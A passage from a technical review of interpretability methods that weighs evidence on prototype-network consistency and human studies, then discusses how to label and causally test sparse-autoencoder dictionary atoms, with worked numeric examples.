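| Revised ProtoPNet | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

Across five backbones, at most 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. A few well-chosen pictures in a paper can easily hide this.

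The last row shows Huang and colleagues' own model, which also has a new similarity function and a penalty that keeps the prototypes of a class different from one another. With only these two changes, ProtoPNet reached a consistency of 52.9%. Letting each class score depend only on that class's prototypes raised it to 67.5%. In the original design, a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow has to match that bird's wing but ignore the almost identical wing of the field sparrow, and this may push the prototype towards other parts of the bird. Adding a loss that makes late layers preserve the spatial pattern of early ones raised consistency to 70.6%.

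Models with higher scores also tended to be more accurate, so making prototypes more consistent need not reduce accuracy. But a prototype can pass without representing any one part, because the box covers about a tenth of a standard 224-pixel photograph and can contain several parts. The scores also depend on the enlarged similarity grid to locate each match. That grid was unreliable in the tests of highlighted patches, so a low score may partly reflect errors in locating the match.

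Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures and used PRP to avoid the second weakness. They adapted the consistency score to average over all body parts, and it was still low for all three designs, though slightly better for PIP-Net. ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background most. ProtoPNet's optional step for removing background prototypes removed only about 108 of 2,000 and left the overlap nearly unchanged.

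PIP-Net's prototypes also changed least under a combination of mild noise, blur, compression and shifts in colour and brightness, as one would expect from its training on pairs of altered copies. Each design might still produce better prototypes with its own training recipe. When Schlinge and colleagues looked at the examples themselves, they could often guess a concept from one picture, but the closest training patch then suggested something else. On a dataset of animals, they could hardly recognise concepts as simple as a zebra's stripes.

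### What people can infer from the examples

None of these scores measures whether the examples help a person understand the model. *HIVE*, a framework that Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2022, tests this with people. It includes a large study that compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of a picture that influenced a prediction. Baniecki and Biecek cite this work as evidence of confirmation bias, because people who expect two patches to look alike tend to see a resemblance. Huang and colleagues object that such studies take a lot of labour and give subjective results. That is a reason to use automatic scores as well, but they can't replace studies with people for testing whether an explanation is understood.

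Ma and colleagues ran a smaller study, modelled on *HIVE*, to test ProtoConcepts, which illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one. They picked ten test photographs at random and, for each, took the two species to which the model gave the highest probabilities. Participants saw the strongest prototype matches for both species, without the probabilities, and had to say which species the model had predicted. One survey used explanations from ProtoPNet and the other from ProtoConcepts. Ma and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded one from each survey because of nonsensical written answers.

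| Explanation | Correct answers | p-value against guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, one patch per prototype | 51.5% | 0.29 |
| ProtoConcepts, several patches per prototype | 62.1% | 0.00003 |

The difference between the two groups was also statistically significant (p = 0.003). With one patch per prototype, people did no better than chance, even though the patches came directly from the model's calculation. Two of the co-authors, Chen and Rudin, helped create ProtoPNet, so this remedy comes partly from people who defend the method.

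Showing several patches helped, but people still answered almost four questions in ten incorrectly. The statistical tests show that the result would probably hold for other participants. They provide much weaker evidence that it would hold for other photographs, since everyone saw explanations for the same ten. The two surveys also used different trained models, so some of the gain may come from better prototypes instead of the additional patches.

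### The inputs that activate an atom most

Researchers usually name a dictionary atom after the inputs with its largest codes, but these can suggest a narrower concept than the full set of inputs that activate the atom. Suppose activations have one coordinate for "dog" and one for "grass", and an atom's code is the dot product of the activation with (0.8, 0.6). A dog on a lawn at (5, 4) then has a code of 6.4, a dog indoors at (5, 0) has 4.0, and an empty lawn at (0, 4) has 2.4. The top examples all show dogs on lawns, although either a dog or a lawn is enough to activate the atom.

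If the data contain 10 dogs on lawns, 200 dogs indoors and 300 empty lawns, the top 10 pictures account for only 4% of the atom's total activity. The largest codes tend to come from inputs that combine everything the atom responds to, so a researcher can easily mistake an atom that responds to either dogs or grass for one that requires both.

The top examples also depend on the dataset. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for the same direction in BERT could suggest different concepts in different datasets. Prototype classifiers provide more recent evidence. The original PIP-Net study measured how consistently each prototype matched the same bird part in its ten closest training images. Schlinge and colleagues used the whole test set and found much lower consistency. Part of the drop may come from their coarser grid and different score, but looking only at the ten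 closest images is bound to favour whatever the prototype matches best.

Ma and colleagues give a similar example with the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the prototype stood for the red throat, while the several patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader concept, the grey head and its transition to the body. The two prototypes come from separately trained models, so they may not represent the same thing. But if ProtoPNet's prototype did represent the broader concept, the single patch would not have shown it.

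A simple remedy is to sample inputs from the whole range of codes, including some that resemble the top examples but have a code of zero. The researcher can then check whether the proposed label predicts the codes of new inputs. In the example, the label "dog on a lawn" would fail to predict the codes of the 200 indoor dogs.

This check is still necessary with a hull constraint, which also leaves three possible choices for the example: the input with the largest weight in the atom's mixture, the input whose activation is closest in direction to the atom, or the input with the largest code. These can be different inputs. For example, the activation (0.4, 0.3) points exactly along the atom (0.8, 0.6), but its code is only 0.5. A researcher who chooses the example by direction may show an input on which the atom is barely active.

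### Removing and adding an atom

Even an accurate label may describe something that the network represents but never uses. To find out whether the network uses an atom, a researcher has to change the atom's contribution and measure the output. An SAE splits an activation x into

x = z₁d₁ + … + zₖdₖ + b + e

where b is the constant offset and e is the reconstruction error. To remove atom i, the researcher passes x − zᵢdᵢ to the next layer. Keeping e in place ensures that the SAE's own errors don't contribute to the effect. To add the atom, the researcher passes x + cdᵢ instead, with c no larger than the codes that the atom has on real inputs.

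Almost any change to an activation affects the output a little, so the effect of removing the atom should be compared with the effect of another change. One option is to remove a random vector of the same length as the atom's contribution. If the next step is a linear score w·x, removing the atom changes the score by −zᵢ(w·dᵢ). In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with w, so an atom with a cosine of 0.5 has about 14 times the effect. Differences between pairs of real activations, scaled to the same length, are a stricter comparison because they follow directions in which the data vary.

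The other comparison is with atoms from a free dictionary that are active equally often and make equally large contributions. Without this comparison, a strong effect isn't evidence for the hull constraint. In the *HiPACE* experiment, for example, the effect of the parent directions meant little because the child directions had the same median effect.

Adding or removing an atom can also move an activation away from the data, even when the atom itself is close to the data. In the earlier triangle with corners at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), adding the atom (1, 3) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4, 4), which is far outside the triangle, although the atom is a real activation. Removing an atom can have the same effect. The activation (1.5, 1.5) is three eighths of (3, 1) plus three eighths of (1, 3), and removing the second part gives (1.125, 0.375), which is also outside the triangle.

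Moving an activation part of the way towards the atom does keep it inside the hull. For example, halfway from (3, 1) to (1, 3) is (2, 2). Fel and colleagues argue that pushing along free atoms may not trigger any meaningful mechanism. Their argument therefore favours grounded atoms most clearly when the researcher moves activations towards the atoms instead of adding or subtracting the atoms.

A large effect can still be misleading, because the intervention may change the output through a mechanism that real inputs don't use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Matched inputs can help detect this. If an atom seems to represent stripes, the researcher can remove it from the activation of a striped shirt and compare the output with that for the same shirt without stripes. If the outputs differ greatly, the atom probably carries only part of what the network uses to recognise stripes, or none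 of it.

There is some causal evidence for atoms with a hull constraint, such as the removal test that Wedenborg and colleagues ran on their polytopal network. But that network learned to compute with its archetypes, so the result doesn't apply to dictionaries fitted after training. Removing the largest weight also tends to move the activation farther than removing a random one, which could explain part of the difference between the two removals.

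Fel and colleagues' importance scores for the archetypal SAE on DINOv2 amount to a removal test, because each score equals the fall in the average class score if the atom's contribution were removed. But the scores apply to the linear classifier on top of DINOv2, not to DINOv2's own layers. Their masking experiment on "Elsewhere" atoms shows which parts of a picture activate an atom, but not how the atom affects the output. The benchmark against class directions compares hull-constrained atoms with free ones, but it measures angles rather than effects on the output.

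A direct test would remove atoms at a middle layer of the network and compare the effects for hull-constrained and free dictionaries with the same size, sparsity and reconstruction error. If both kinds of atom had equally specific effects on the output, the constraint might still make atoms easier to illustrate, but it would not make them a better description of what the network computes.
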